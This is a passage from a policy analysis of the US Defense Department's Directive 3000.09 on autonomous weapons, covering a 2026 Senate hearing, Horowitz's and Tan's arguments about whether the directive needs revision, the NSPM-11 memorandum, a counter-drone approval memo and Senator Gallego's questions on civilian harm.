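The third premise is the easiest to overstate, because the directive in force in 2026 does account for drones and AI. Its opening section applies it to "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection". The directive also makes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer responsible for monitoring AI capabilities in weapons and for issuing guidance on how to test them.

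That claim would have been fairer as a criticism of the 2012 version. In 2022 Horowitz, who was about to lead the revision, pointed out that the Pentagon wrote the original before it had a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, ethical principles for AI or a chief digital and AI office, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The 2023 revision incorporated the principles and the new office.

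Ernst said the department was combining AI targeting with munitions "at a pace" the directive was not designed for. This claim about speed is much easier to defend than a claim that the directive fails to cover AI. Senior review handles weapons one at a time, and each goes through it twice. That works for a missile that takes ten years to develop, but it is less clear that it works for drones whose makers change them every few weeks.

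The directive's history also supports Ernst's argument, though she didn't cite it. Horowitz confirmed in the same 2022 remarks that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review process, almost ten years after Carter created it. The officials who rewrote the directive over the following months therefore had little or no experience of putting even one weapon through the review, let alone dozens a year. They would have had to guess how much capacity it needed, though they might have guessed correctly.

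The same fact could be used against Ernst, because a process that nobody used for a decade can't have had much of a backlog. Whether it counts against her depends on why nobody used it, and Horowitz did not say in his remarks whether the services had no such weapons to submit or were avoiding the paperwork.

### From "outpaced" to "update it"

If all three premises are true, the Pentagon should probably change something about how it governs these weapons, but it could do so without changing the directive's text. It could hire more testers, build more test ranges or issue new guidance under the existing text. Ernst's question is compatible with this, because she asked about the "governance framework", which is broader than one directive, and asked for a remedy only if the framework was falling behind.

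Her argument also doesn't settle whether the rules should be stricter or looser. If weapons are arriving faster than officials can review them, the department could add reviewers and catch more problems, or it could exempt more weapons from review. Michael could agree with Ernst immediately because her argument allowed for either. He wanted a policy that changes more often and she wanted "proper oversight", but neither proposed specific wording for the new directive.

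Ernst also did not identify an outdated clause, a weapon that had escaped review or been delayed by it, or an accident that better rules would have prevented. The setting partly explains this. Senators had five minutes each, in public, and Slotkin had opened by saying that the subject is often complicated to discuss in unclassified hearings. Ernst may have known of cases she was not free to mention. Still, her public argument consists of a plausible worry and a very large budget figure, without an example of the directive failing.

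In her last round of questions, Ernst asked Michael how to make sure that prototypes reach production. She said that getting the best technology to troops as quickly as possible "has long been my priority", so her argument about the directive wasn't a call to slow down.

### Slotkin's "left and right limits"

Slotkin spoke straight after Ernst and said there were "a lot of questions about how this governance should be done". She was mainly interested in who should answer them.

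Slotkin compared AI with the atomic bomb. The US government paid for the research that produced the bomb, whereas private companies are producing the most powerful AI. She thought this put more responsibility on Congress, because the companies would otherwise end up making the rules. She said Congress had insisted on real oversight of nuclear energy, a technology with "the potential for life and death", rather than telling the private sector to "go bonkers" with it. Its job now, she said, was to provide "left and right limits" for AI.

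Slotkin also applied the comparison to adversaries. Earlier in the hearing, she had called it "a conundrum" that the United States needs guardrails while China has none, and had asked Michael how the country could keep its values and still win. Michael talked about chips, electricity and the theft of American AI models, but not about guardrails. Slotkin later returned to the issue, saying that the United States had never trusted the Soviet Union to do the right thing with nuclear weapons but had gone into arms control anyway. She wasn't willing to conclude that "we should say no rules" because the Chinese would do bad things.

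Slotkin's comparison gives Congress a bit too much credit. Military Times pointed out that the Roosevelt administration often hid from Congress where the bomb money was going. In 1946, the year after Hiroshima, Congress passed the law that put atomic energy under civilian control, so the oversight Slotkin admired came after the weapon. The comparison is also loose because the government owned the technology in the 1940s, whereas with AI Congress would have to supervise both the Pentagon and the companies it buys from. Some of those companies want tighter limits than the Pentagon does.

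Slotkin's main point is about authority and would hold even if the nuclear comparison were a poor one, but it differs from Ernst's. The Pentagon could satisfy Ernst without a new law by reviewing its framework and fixing any problems it found. That wouldn't satisfy Slotkin, who wanted Congress to set the limits and had already introduced a bill to do so. She didn't mention Directive 3000.09 or DAWG, and after her remarks on governance she spent the rest of her time on chip sales and Anthropic.

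### How one senator became "senators"

Military Times reported that "some senators worry" that Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons. That wording is defensible if "some senators" means Ernst and Slotkin, the two senators in the article, and Ernst did credit Slotkin with the general point about policy. But the report conflates a question about one directive with a broader speech about who should govern AI. The Cipher Brief more carefully attributed the remark about the directive to Ernst alone. The War Department's article on the hearing covered Michael's six technology priorities and omitted the exchange.

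The other senators asked about other subjects. Reed asked for budget figures. Jeanne Shaheen asked about unexplained health incidents among government personnel, small-business research grants and the disposal of toxic chemicals at military bases. Peters asked about lasers for shooting down drone swarms, then about Anthropic. Kelly asked only about Anthropic. The transcript lists Tim Kaine as present but records no question from him. Kelly later took up the issue, adding a provision to the Senate's defense bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

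The hearing raised three possible gaps: policy may not be growing with the programs, the department is joining AI targeting to munitions faster than expected when the directive was written, and nobody confirmed a formal review. Other people have since raised more specific problems that were not part of Ernst's argument.

Ernst didn't raise several reasonable concerns that would strengthen her argument. Writing about NSPM-11 in July, Tan asked how tightly an operator has to define a "specific target group". Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation. Tan also asked where the directive would place AI agents that plan operations and propose courses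 of action to commanders. In September, critics at another hearing in Washington warned that AI may pick targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026).

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat who was not at the hearing, had nearly the opposite worry. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes a letter he sent to Hegseth dated 12 June, a week after NSPM-11. In it, Gallego described the existing directive as the core of a set of "rigorous procedures" and asked whether the Pentagon could safely rewrite it in 90 days. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. An adversary, he added, might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to trigger such an incident, hoping the host country would then restrict American access to its bases or airspace. He also asked whether DAWG had any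 staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm, and requested answers by 26 June.

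## The case that the directive still works and needs only limited changes

Gallego defended the existing rules mostly because he feared what might replace them, but some of the people who know the directive best think it is good policy. The fullest defense comes from Michael Horowitz, now at the University of Pennsylvania and the Council on Foreign Relations, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023. A year before the hearing, his *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) called it "a strong policy" that allows the military to build autonomous weapons while making sure they work. He was defending his own office's work, though he admitted that the rewrite had failed to clear up several misunderstandings.

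Gregory Allen of CSIS expressed a similar view two weeks before Ernst spoke, telling ABC News that he believes the system in place is effective against misuse of AI (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). His brief, general assessment is little evidence of whether the directive can cope with a budget like DAWG's.

The position of Paul Scharre, who led the 2012 drafting group, is less clear. His detailed commentary on the directive dates from February 2023, and his more recent remarks are mostly about the future of warfare. In December 2025 he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that keeping a human in the loop is "not actually official US policy", and worried that combat might eventually become too fast for people to control. He was thinking of the next several decades, so these remarks are weak evidence of whether he thinks the directive still works.

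### Rules about what a weapon does

The main reason to expect the directive to keep working as technology changes is that it classifies weapons by what they do, regardless of their software. The Harpy, which uses a stored library of radar signals, belongs in the same category as a newer drone that analyzes camera images with a neural network, as long as no person chose the target.

Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, took off in 2012 and soon replaced most of the image-recognition methods then in use. The directive's distinction between a target chosen by a person and one chosen by a weapon still made sense after that change, whereas rules written for the older methods would have been out of date almost immediately.

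Horowitz applied the approach to four weapons, some real and some hypothetical. The first was the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended Navy ships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it, but can switch it to an automatic mode when there are too many incoming missiles for a person to handle. Horowitz found human judgment in the commander's decision to authorize the system and the sailor's decision to turn on the automatic mode.

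His second weapon was a future air-to-air missile that would use AI to recognize its target after launch and could not be recalled. A commander would still authorize the attack and a pilot would still fire the missile, so the only difference from today's radar-guided missiles would be a more capable seeker.

Horowitz's third case, a harder one, involved the uncrewed jets that the Air Force is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters. A human pilot would oversee any use of force by these jets, but Horowitz imagined a later generation allowed to find and shoot down enemy bombers on its own. He thought the directive could accommodate this if tests had shown that the software identified bombers accurately, because the commander who sent the jets would remain responsible for the attack.

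An autonomous tank was the hardest case because it would meet far more varied targets and situations. Horowitz expected it to need much more human oversight and a narrower mission unless AI improved a great deal. The same standard therefore leads to different requirements for targeting a bomber in open sky and a person in a street, without a separate rule for each.

The approach can also deal with technologies the directive never names, such as large language models. In March 2026 Horowitz told Jordan Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that it was hard to imagine these models passing the Pentagon's review, even if engineers could fit one onto a weapon. In October he and Lauren Kahn argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that a weapon needs software with a narrow, well-defined job, and that a general-purpose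 model would greatly increase the testing needed to prove that the weapon works.

The argument is convincing for the directive's categories but less so for its testing rules. The 2023 revision had to add requirements for auditable data and rapid reprogramming, largely because machine learning had created problems that the 2012 text didn't address. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, complained that any policy on this technology will be outdated six months later, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. His complaint is probably wrong about the definition of an autonomous weapon, though it is closer to right about how best to test one.

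### Room to grow

The directive only sets out what a program has to do before its weapon is fielded. It bans nothing, so buying more autonomous weapons can't violate it, whereas each new program would make a ban or a cap harder to maintain.

Horowitz pointed out that the directive doesn't restrict research, experiments or prototypes. DAWG could test a hundred drone designs, abandon ninety, and seek senior approval only for those of the remaining ten that need it.

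Horowitz thinks the directive exempts the right systems from senior review, because ordinary checks are enough for non-lethal systems and for the kinds of defensive weapons that ships and bases have used for decades. He describes the senior review of the remaining weapons as a "simple checklist" drawn from existing rules. For each weapon, he says, the services "just need to prove it can be effectively and legally used". A weapon that nobody could use lawfully, for example, would fail its legal review even without Directive 3000.09.

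Horowitz argues that the checklist is useful even if it only repeats other rules, because it makes senior leaders take another look at weapons that might "raise eyebrows". He says their approval also gives troops more confidence in using those weapons.

He gave no figures for how many weapons had been through the review or how long it took. He said no weapon had triggered the full process by 2022, so the claim that the review is a light burden is based mostly on reading the checklist. The checklist is short, but proving that a drone can tell a rocket launcher from a logging truck in bad weather could take months on a test range.

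### Trust, myths and slow adoption

Horowitz also argues that the directive can speed up the adoption of autonomous weapons. A soldier who launches a drone into heavy jamming can't correct its mistakes and has to rely on earlier testing. If the soldier doesn't trust the tests, the drone may go unused. This is plausible, but Horowitz offers no survey or comparison to show that troops use reviewed weapons more readily.

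There is better evidence for Horowitz's complaint that myths about the directive discourage the development of autonomous weapons. An engineer who thinks the Pentagon prohibits these weapons may never propose one. Horowitz wants officials to explain the policy better and to stop talking about humans being in, on or out of "the loop". He thinks the phrase implies constant supervision that even ordinary guided missiles don't have.

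Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, but in June 2026, more than three years after the revision, a Defense Department official still told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The official's mistake supports Horowitz's point about myths, but it also suggests that better communication isn't enough. Stating outright in the next version that the policy has no such requirement would be a small and apparently useful change.

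### The definitions Tan would revise

Noah Tan's July 2026 article, written after Trump ordered the update, gives the most specific list of proposed changes. Tan rejects a "wholesale overhaul" but wants tighter definitions.

The most important change concerns the term "specific target group". Tan reads the repeated word "particular" in the directive's examples as a hint that "any armored vehicle" or "any hostile soldier" would be too broad, and wants the Pentagon to state clearly how broad a target group can be.

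The vague definition also makes it unclear who is responsible in Tan's example of the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones violate the law of war while hunting down tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the commander will have approved an attack on a group that no longer existed in that form. Tan doesn't offer replacement wording, but an obvious fix would be to require new approval once a group has spread beyond a certain area or a certain time has passed.

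If the definition's "specific target group" can include every tank in a valley, a drone that searches the valley and chooses which tanks to attack could be called semi-autonomous and so avoid senior review.

Tan would also clarify how the categories apply to weapons that can do more than their users let them. Anduril, an American defense company, makes Altius drones that can recognize and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to attack. Tan concludes that the drones could be autonomous but are reportedly operated as semi-autonomous weapons. Under the current text, whether such a drone needs senior review depends on whether anyone intends to use it in an autonomous mode, which is hard for an outsider to check. Checking is harder still because contractors, as Tan points out, tend to describe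 their products in whatever terms win contracts.

The third repair would be to settle where AI planning agents belong. Tan doesn't ask for a new standard of human judgment.

Tan's article suggests an argument against an overhaul but never sets it out in full. Weapons as different as the Harpy and Russia's V2U, a drone that reportedly uses AI to find and attack targets without a radio link, can be classified by who judges the target. The hard cases are the borderline ones, so it makes sense to change how the directive handles those. The directive's terms have also entered public debate, and Tan wants Congress, companies and the military to share a vocabulary. Replacing all the terms would make that harder.

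A larger rewrite also creates more chances to lose a safeguard, which Gallego (2026) feared. Even the modest 2023 revision dropped the explicit rule about drones that lose contact with their operators.

### Ernst's objection about pace

Little of this directly addresses Ernst's complaint, which was about pace. Rules with good definitions can still fail if too many weapons arrive too quickly for anyone to apply them properly.

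Wood and Hamilton (2026) explain in *Winning by the Rules* that military AI benefits from retraining on fresh battlefield data, but testing one version can take longer than its maker needs to produce the next. A weapon's software may therefore be obsolete by the time officials approve it. If testers find a fault that late, engineers have to fix it in every version they have built since. Wood and Hamilton think this time pressure is greatest for the review under Directive 3000.09.

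The Pentagon also appears to struggle to follow sensible AI rules it already has. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. The office that helps teach staff about the tenets had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest.

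Ten officials are a very small sample, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a 2021 memo rather than the directive. But the directive requires monitoring of weapons after fielding and holds weapons that use AI to the department's ethical principles, from which the tenets evolved, so a shortage of people who understand the tenets is a bad sign for the directive too.

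Horowitz's 2025 article provides most of a reply to the senators' argument. Only some autonomous weapons need the extra review, so much of what DAWG adds as it grows might never go to the senior officials. Most of the lengthy testing is needed for every weapon and would still be necessary if Hegseth cancelled the directive.

Wood and Hamilton agree that cutting bureaucracy won't make machine learning easy to test. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies, which could take or ignore the advice. Evidence for the review would then build up while engineers were still designing the weapon. Nothing in the directive seems to prevent this, so the Pentagon could try it without changing the text.

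Horowitz also trusts the military's own incentives, telling Schneider that "nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries". That is less reassuring for cheap drones than for expensive missiles. Allen told ABC News that a drone using AI to navigate by camera is "probably less reliable" than a Tomahawk cruise missile but costs a fraction as much. A military could sensibly buy such drones and accept that some will miss, but a miss could hit an apartment building and harm people who had no say in that decision.

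The reply is a fairly good answer to the claim that the directive's text is broken, but it is much weaker evidence that the department has enough testers and reviewers to apply that text to dozens of new designs.

### Where the defenders accept change

Tan concedes that autonomy may no longer be found mainly in the weapon. If many sensors, drones and planning programs work as one network, definitions that focus on a single weapon will be harder to apply. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and would treat the whole chain of software as a weapon system, while Horowitz and Kahn insist that tools for recommending targets "are not weapon systems".

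Even so, Horowitz told Schneider that he worries more about senior commanders trusting tools like Maven too much than about a rogue swarm of drones. He doesn't see this as a flaw in the directive, which he considers a policy on developing and fielding weapons, while the law of war and separate Pentagon guidance govern decisions to use force. His reading is a little narrower than the text, which also covers the "employment" of weapons. When Schneider asked what those laws are worth if the Pentagon's leaders ignore them, Horowitz said that would be "a Pentagon-following-the-law issue" rather than an AI one. He's right, but this means that part of his confidence in the directive comes from expecting less of it than Slotkin wants from the rules.

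Horowitz concedes more in his October article with Kahn, where they argue that people should ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous, and that policymakers need a framework to address this. The directive has some of this flexibility, since its exemptions depend on a weapon's target, its use and whether an operator supervises it. But senior review still begins with the yes-or-no question of whether the weapon is autonomous, which is a crude starting point by Horowitz and Kahn's own reasoning.

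## The administration's case for a faster, more flexible directive

Emil Michael also wanted policy to account for degrees of risk and to change more often. In an answer to Ernst of about 200 words, he gave his reasons but named no weapon that Directive 3000.09 had blocked or delayed. NSPM-11, Trump's order to update the directive, doesn't name one either. The administration's public case is mostly about weapons it wants in the future.

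### Adversaries, mines and missiles

Michael pointed first to "the threat environment, what is possible by the adversary". He gave no example then, but according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, he had already told Slotkin that the Chinese Communist Party can direct the country's AI industry to build whatever it wants. He had also said that China was copying American models for a fraction of their cost and removing the guardrails. If he's right, the Chinese military may get capable AI sooner than American planners would like. But that doesn't show that the directive is holding the United States back, and a country can respond to a fast rival by hiring more testers as well as by changing its rules.

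The military's new targeting doctrine, which officials approved in April but did not publish, makes the argument more directly. According to NDTV, it says that faster wars and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns that relying on AI alone creates serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" without supplying any. An updated Directive 3000.09 would be an obvious place for them.

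In September Hegseth also argued that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing had spread low-cost, precise weapons. The Straits Times put drones' share of Russian casualties in Ukraine at about 70%. That estimate doesn't separate autonomous drones from remotely piloted ones, so it is better evidence for buying drones than for changing the rules on autonomy.

Michael's second reason was the war with Iran, which had made him want autonomous systems that find and destroy sea mines. Autonomy suits this job because radio waves barely travel through seawater, so an operator on a ship can't watch live video from a vehicle near the seabed unless a cable connects them. Using an autonomous vehicle also keeps sailors out of the minefield.

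Michael also discussed Golden Dome, Trump's planned shield against missile attacks on the United States. He said it would include a space-based interceptor that would try to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile could separate into decoys and several munitions.

An officer would have only part of those 90 seconds to make a decision. A satellite has to detect the launch, software has to calculate the missile's path, and the interceptor has to reach it. If detection and tracking took 30 seconds and the interceptor's flight took 40, the officer would have 20 seconds left. That is enough time to press a button, but hardly enough to investigate whether the rocket is carrying a warhead or a weather satellite.

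Michael's most striking example, the interceptor, does little to show that the directive is out of date. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or set a minimum time for a decision. Senior officials would review the interceptor's design and test results long before anyone had to use it, so the review wouldn't take up any of the 90 seconds. A commander could exercise judgment by deciding when to switch the system on, perhaps only during a crisis. The department also had time for a review, since Michael told Senator Peters that Golden Dome's main demonstration would be in the summer of 2028.

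The mine-clearing vehicle is a better argument for change. The directive doesn't apply if the vehicle only finds mines, because it isn't a weapon. If it also blows them up without asking an operator, it is probably an autonomous weapon, and none of the four exemptions from senior review clearly fits. It would need the same signatures as a drone that searches a forest for rocket launchers, even though its normal target is an explosive device with nobody inside.

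### Sorting weapons by risk

Michael told Ernst that "there are going to be different risk levels" and that policies have to account for them. The 2023 directive's exemptions already account for risk to some extent, but a comparison of five systems shows that the results don't always match the danger. The entries for the mine-destroying vehicle and the interceptor are interpretations of the directive's text, because the department hasn't published a decision on either.

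| System | What it might hit by mistake | Senior review under the 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle that only finds mines | Nothing, though a mine it missed could sink a ship | Outside the directive |
| Underwater vehicle that finds and destroys mines by itself | A diver, cable or pipeline | Probably required |
| Supervised laser that defends a base against drones | A friendly or civilian aircraft | Exempt |
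| Space-based missile interceptor | A satellite launch or a missile test | Probably required, unless officials count it as base defense |
| Drone that searches a forest for rocket launchers | A civilian truck and its driver | Required |

A laser that brought down an airliner would do far more harm than an underwater vehicle that cut a cable, yet the laser is exempt and the vehicle probably isn't. The laser is exempt because a supervisor can stop it and a base under drone attack has to respond quickly. Still, Michael has a point that the categories are rough.

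A finer scale could make some rules stricter. A scale that counted only the people near a target would rank the interceptor close to the bottom, because its targets would usually have no people on board. But if it mistakenly destroyed a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite, China, which has nuclear weapons, might treat this as an act of war. The interceptor therefore deserves a very careful review, even if the officers operating it will never have time for one.

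Michael told Ernst that policy had to be consistent with American values, the threat and the state of the technology, but he didn't explain what should happen when these conflict. Suppose China fielded drones that attack people without any human approval, and American engineers could build equally good ones. The threat and the state of the technology would then be reasons to build them, but doing so might be inconsistent with American values. A new directive would have to address cases like this or leave them to the officials who review each weapon.

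### Reviewing the rules every year

Michael expected policy on autonomous weapons to change more often than it had, and thought it should. The department had revised the directive's substance only once in the thirteen and a half years before the hearing. CSIS describes NSPM-11 as putting the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. That slightly overstates the change, because Pentagon directives already had a ten-year limit, but moving to a yearly review is still a big change.

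The case for yearly reviews is strongest for the testing rules, which should be checked regularly to see whether the tests still catch the failures that matter. Engineers keep finding new ways that image recognition can fail, and a requirement that made sense for a drone with one recognition model may not suit a swarm whose members share what they see.

The case for a faster, more flexible directive is weaker for the definitions, which still worked after deep learning arrived. Changing them often would also create problems for developers. If a munition takes four years to go from its first senior approval to its second, the department will have reviewed the directive about four times in that period. A small company that designed its drone to be semi-autonomous under one version could find that the finished product is autonomous under a later one and needs a review that nobody planned for.

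A review doesn't have to end in a change, so the department could check the whole text every year and mostly leave the definitions alone. It could also put the details that change fastest into separate guidance, which the under secretary for policy can already issue under the 2023 directive. Neither Michael nor NSPM-11 explains why this would be too slow.

### The counter-drone memo

The department has already written rules for faster approval of counter-drone systems. It announced them in a press release published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The memo behind the release doesn't amend Directive 3000.09, but it gives a good idea of what officials mean by removing barriers.

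Under the memo, approval authorities must treat delay as an operational risk. They must use earlier approvals and test data to speed up comparable decisions, and may grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. The services can't repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. If an approval authority hasn't acted after 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office.

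Much of this would transfer well to Directive 3000.09. Officials could approve a drone's recognition software for six months in one region, check how it performed, and then extend or withdraw the approval. The 2023 text sets no time limit for a senior review, so a named owner and a deadline for each step would be useful even to people who want a strict review.

Treating delay as a risk is reasonable too, since a base without a working defense may lose people while officials deliberate. But the memo puts more pressure on officials to approve a system than to refuse it. Anyone who denies a request to use a counter-drone system must send written reasons to a task force. The release mentions no such duty for approvals, so a busy reviewer with doubts might find it easier to approve the request.

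Many counter-drone systems are also relatively low-risk. An operator often supervises them, they shoot at machines, and many would be exempt from senior review anyway. A process that works for them might not be careful enough for a munition that flies far from its operator and chooses its own targets. Michael's own idea that different uses carry different risks is a reason not to copy the memo for every weapon.

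### What NSPM-11 orders

The Pentagon doesn't seem to have formally announced an update before Trump ordered one. Michael probably came closest in his answer to Ernst, but he gave no date. Earlier, on 9 January, Hegseth ordered that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, which the Arms Control Association took to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers AI throughout the military and the intelligence agencies, and deals with Directive 3000.09 in one sentence. Hegseth had to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and the department must review it every year. The update must account for rapidly evolving AI, ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities, and follow the memorandum's general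 policy on AI.

The word "weapon" appears in NSPM-11 only in the directive's title. The memorandum doesn't mention senior review or the directive's central standard, human judgment. The closest passage is an accusation that America's competitors use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Trump therefore neither ordered the department to weaken these two rules nor protected them.

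NSPM-11's general policy requires agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to carry out "rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The memorandum doesn't define an unnecessary barrier, so officials could cite it to cut senior review if they think the review mostly repeats other checks, or to keep it if they think it catches mistakes.

#### Testing

The tests that NSPM-11 requires are meant to assure the confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability of AI systems. Apart from reliability, which the memorandum defines as performing as required without failure under given conditions, these are mainly a network administrator's concerns. A drone's software could be secure, available and interoperable and still mistake a school bus for a troop carrier. The directive already requires tests under realistic conditions and against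 an enemy who adapts, which are closer to what a weapon needs.

The deadlines were also in an odd order, because the policy office had to write the new directive's rules on testing a month before the standard methods for testing AI in national security were due. The defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit those methods. A yearly review would let the policy office fix any mismatch, though perhaps not until the following autumn.

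#### Chain of command and controllability

NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control to accomplish a lawful objective. Since the chain consists of individuals, software can't be part of it. That principle is useful for a department building AI agents to help plan operations. But it doesn't settle how much those individuals must know about a particular attack. A general who sends a thousand autonomous drones into a valley without knowing what each will strike is still in the chain of command.

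The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and take corrective action "as needed", but it doesn't specify when the correction has to happen. If an attack drone lost its radio link and hit the wrong truck, it would not count as controllable on a strict reading, because nobody could watch or stop it. It would count on a loose reading, because engineers could study the wreckage and retrain the model before the next launch.

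Directive 3000.09 is stricter for supervised weapons, which operators must be able to stop in time. Operators could lose this guaranteed power to intervene if the update replaces that rule with the memorandum's definition, but not if it adds the definition to the rule.

The White House's idea of control partly concerned suppliers. Its memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This reflects the dispute with Anthropic. At the hearing, Senator Kelly read out a remark from a March podcast in which Michael worried about what would happen if "some guardrail kicked up, some refusal happened" during a battle. Michael replied that the department had frozen Claude's code after designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the company couldn't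 change anything during combat.

Freezing the code removes one danger but also prevents improvements. A drone maker that releases a new recognition model every week would need government approval for each material change, even under a memorandum meant to speed things up. That approval could be quick and low-level, but the administration wants both fast updates from commercial suppliers and firm control over what they change, and officials will sometimes have to choose between the two.

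#### Accountability

The memorandum's section on accountability is mostly about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for meeting "these obligations" and must make sure accountability keeps pace with AI. The obligations concern the rights of American citizens, so the section adds little on who is accountable when an autonomous munition kills the wrong people in another country.

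A Defense Department official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This rightly keeps people accountable, but it is fair to the operator only if testing has shown what the software will do. If the department cut tests and still held operators responsible, they would have to answer for faults they had no way of discovering.

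### How people read the memorandum

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interpreted NSPM-11 as a decisive shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing speed of adoption, partly because Trump rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden-era policy on the same subject. The privacy group EPIC was harsher, accusing the administration in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. But EPIC was mainly concerned with AI in government generally, and surveillance and privacy are separate issues from how the Pentagon tests drones.

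In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises government contractors, told clients that the coming update to Directive 3000.09 could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. The order allows for a radical change, but the department could also comply by keeping the directive's categories and senior review, adding a paragraph on suppliers, and promising to revisit the directive in a year.

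Horowitz, whose office wrote the 2023 version of the directive, assessed the memorandum with a colleague four days after Trump signed it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* gives the memorandum a mixed review and covers what Congress should do next.

American diplomats gave another clue to the administration's thinking in early September, at UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. They and Russian diplomats got several requirements removed from a draft agreement, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which summarizes a Washington Post report based on documents and accounts from three people familiar with the talks. One deleted clause required a person to check certain AI-identified targets before an attack. Another required autonomous weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable"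 manner.

Directive 3000.09 has never required a person to check each target, so the first deletion changes less than it appears to. The second is harder to reconcile with existing policy, because NSPM-11 itself orders agencies to use reliable AI and the directive requires weapons to function as their operators expect. The deletions suggest that the administration wants as few outside constraints as possible, but they don't prove that the Pentagon will drop either idea. A government can reject a duty in a treaty and still keep it in domestic policy, where it can interpret the duty itself.

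### Gallego's six questions

The most detailed objection to the order came from Senator Gallego. His letter of 12 June asked how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Gallego quoted the memorandum's language on "unnecessary barriers" and its plan to adapt commercial and open-source AI, and doubted that anyone had done enough analysis of the dangers. He put six groups of questions to Hegseth:

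1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, or as a result of targets that AI software recommends?
2. Has the department assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to weaken American access to allied bases and airspace? If so, he wanted the assessment.
3. How is it balancing fast adoption against the risk that an enemy will manipulate a weapon into causing such an incident?
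4. What protects civilians in countries that host American forces?
5. Have allies received briefings on autonomous weapons in their territory or passing through it, and how often?
6. Who is responsible for preventing and responding to civilian harm from these weapons and from AI that supports decisions, and does DAWG have its own staff for this?

The questions about allies concern people who were overlooked at the hearing. An American autonomous drone flying from a base in an allied country could crash into a village or attack one of the host country's patrols. The host government would have to explain to its voters why the drone was there, though it may never have seen the test results. If that government closed the base, the Pentagon would lose far more than it had gained by fielding the drone a few months early.

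The letter is less useful as a check on the new text. Gallego didn't ask to see a draft, and none of his six questions mentions senior review, exemptions or waivers, the parts that someone seeking faster approval would be most likely to loosen. Hegseth could have answered all six adequately and still halved the number of required signatures.

Later coverage of the directive does not mention a reply from Hegseth. Gallego told NOTUS that the country should think about the subject constructively "before we just run head on into it". He was objecting mainly to haste, and 90 days is short for a policy that took the department ten years to revise the first time. But Horowitz's office had already done much of the work in 2023, and a narrow update could build on it.

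### No sign of the update by December

The 3 September deadline appears to have passed without a new directive. Officials were still revising the 2023 version later that month, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which summarized the Washington Post. No news report of a finished update seems to have appeared by 2 December 2026.

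That silence isn't conclusive, because the department could have issued the update without telling the public. It approved its new targeting doctrine in April, and outsiders learned of the changes only in June, when Bloomberg reviewed the document. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) also describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. But the 2012 and 2023 versions were both public, and the law requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change, so a new version would be hard to keep secret for long.

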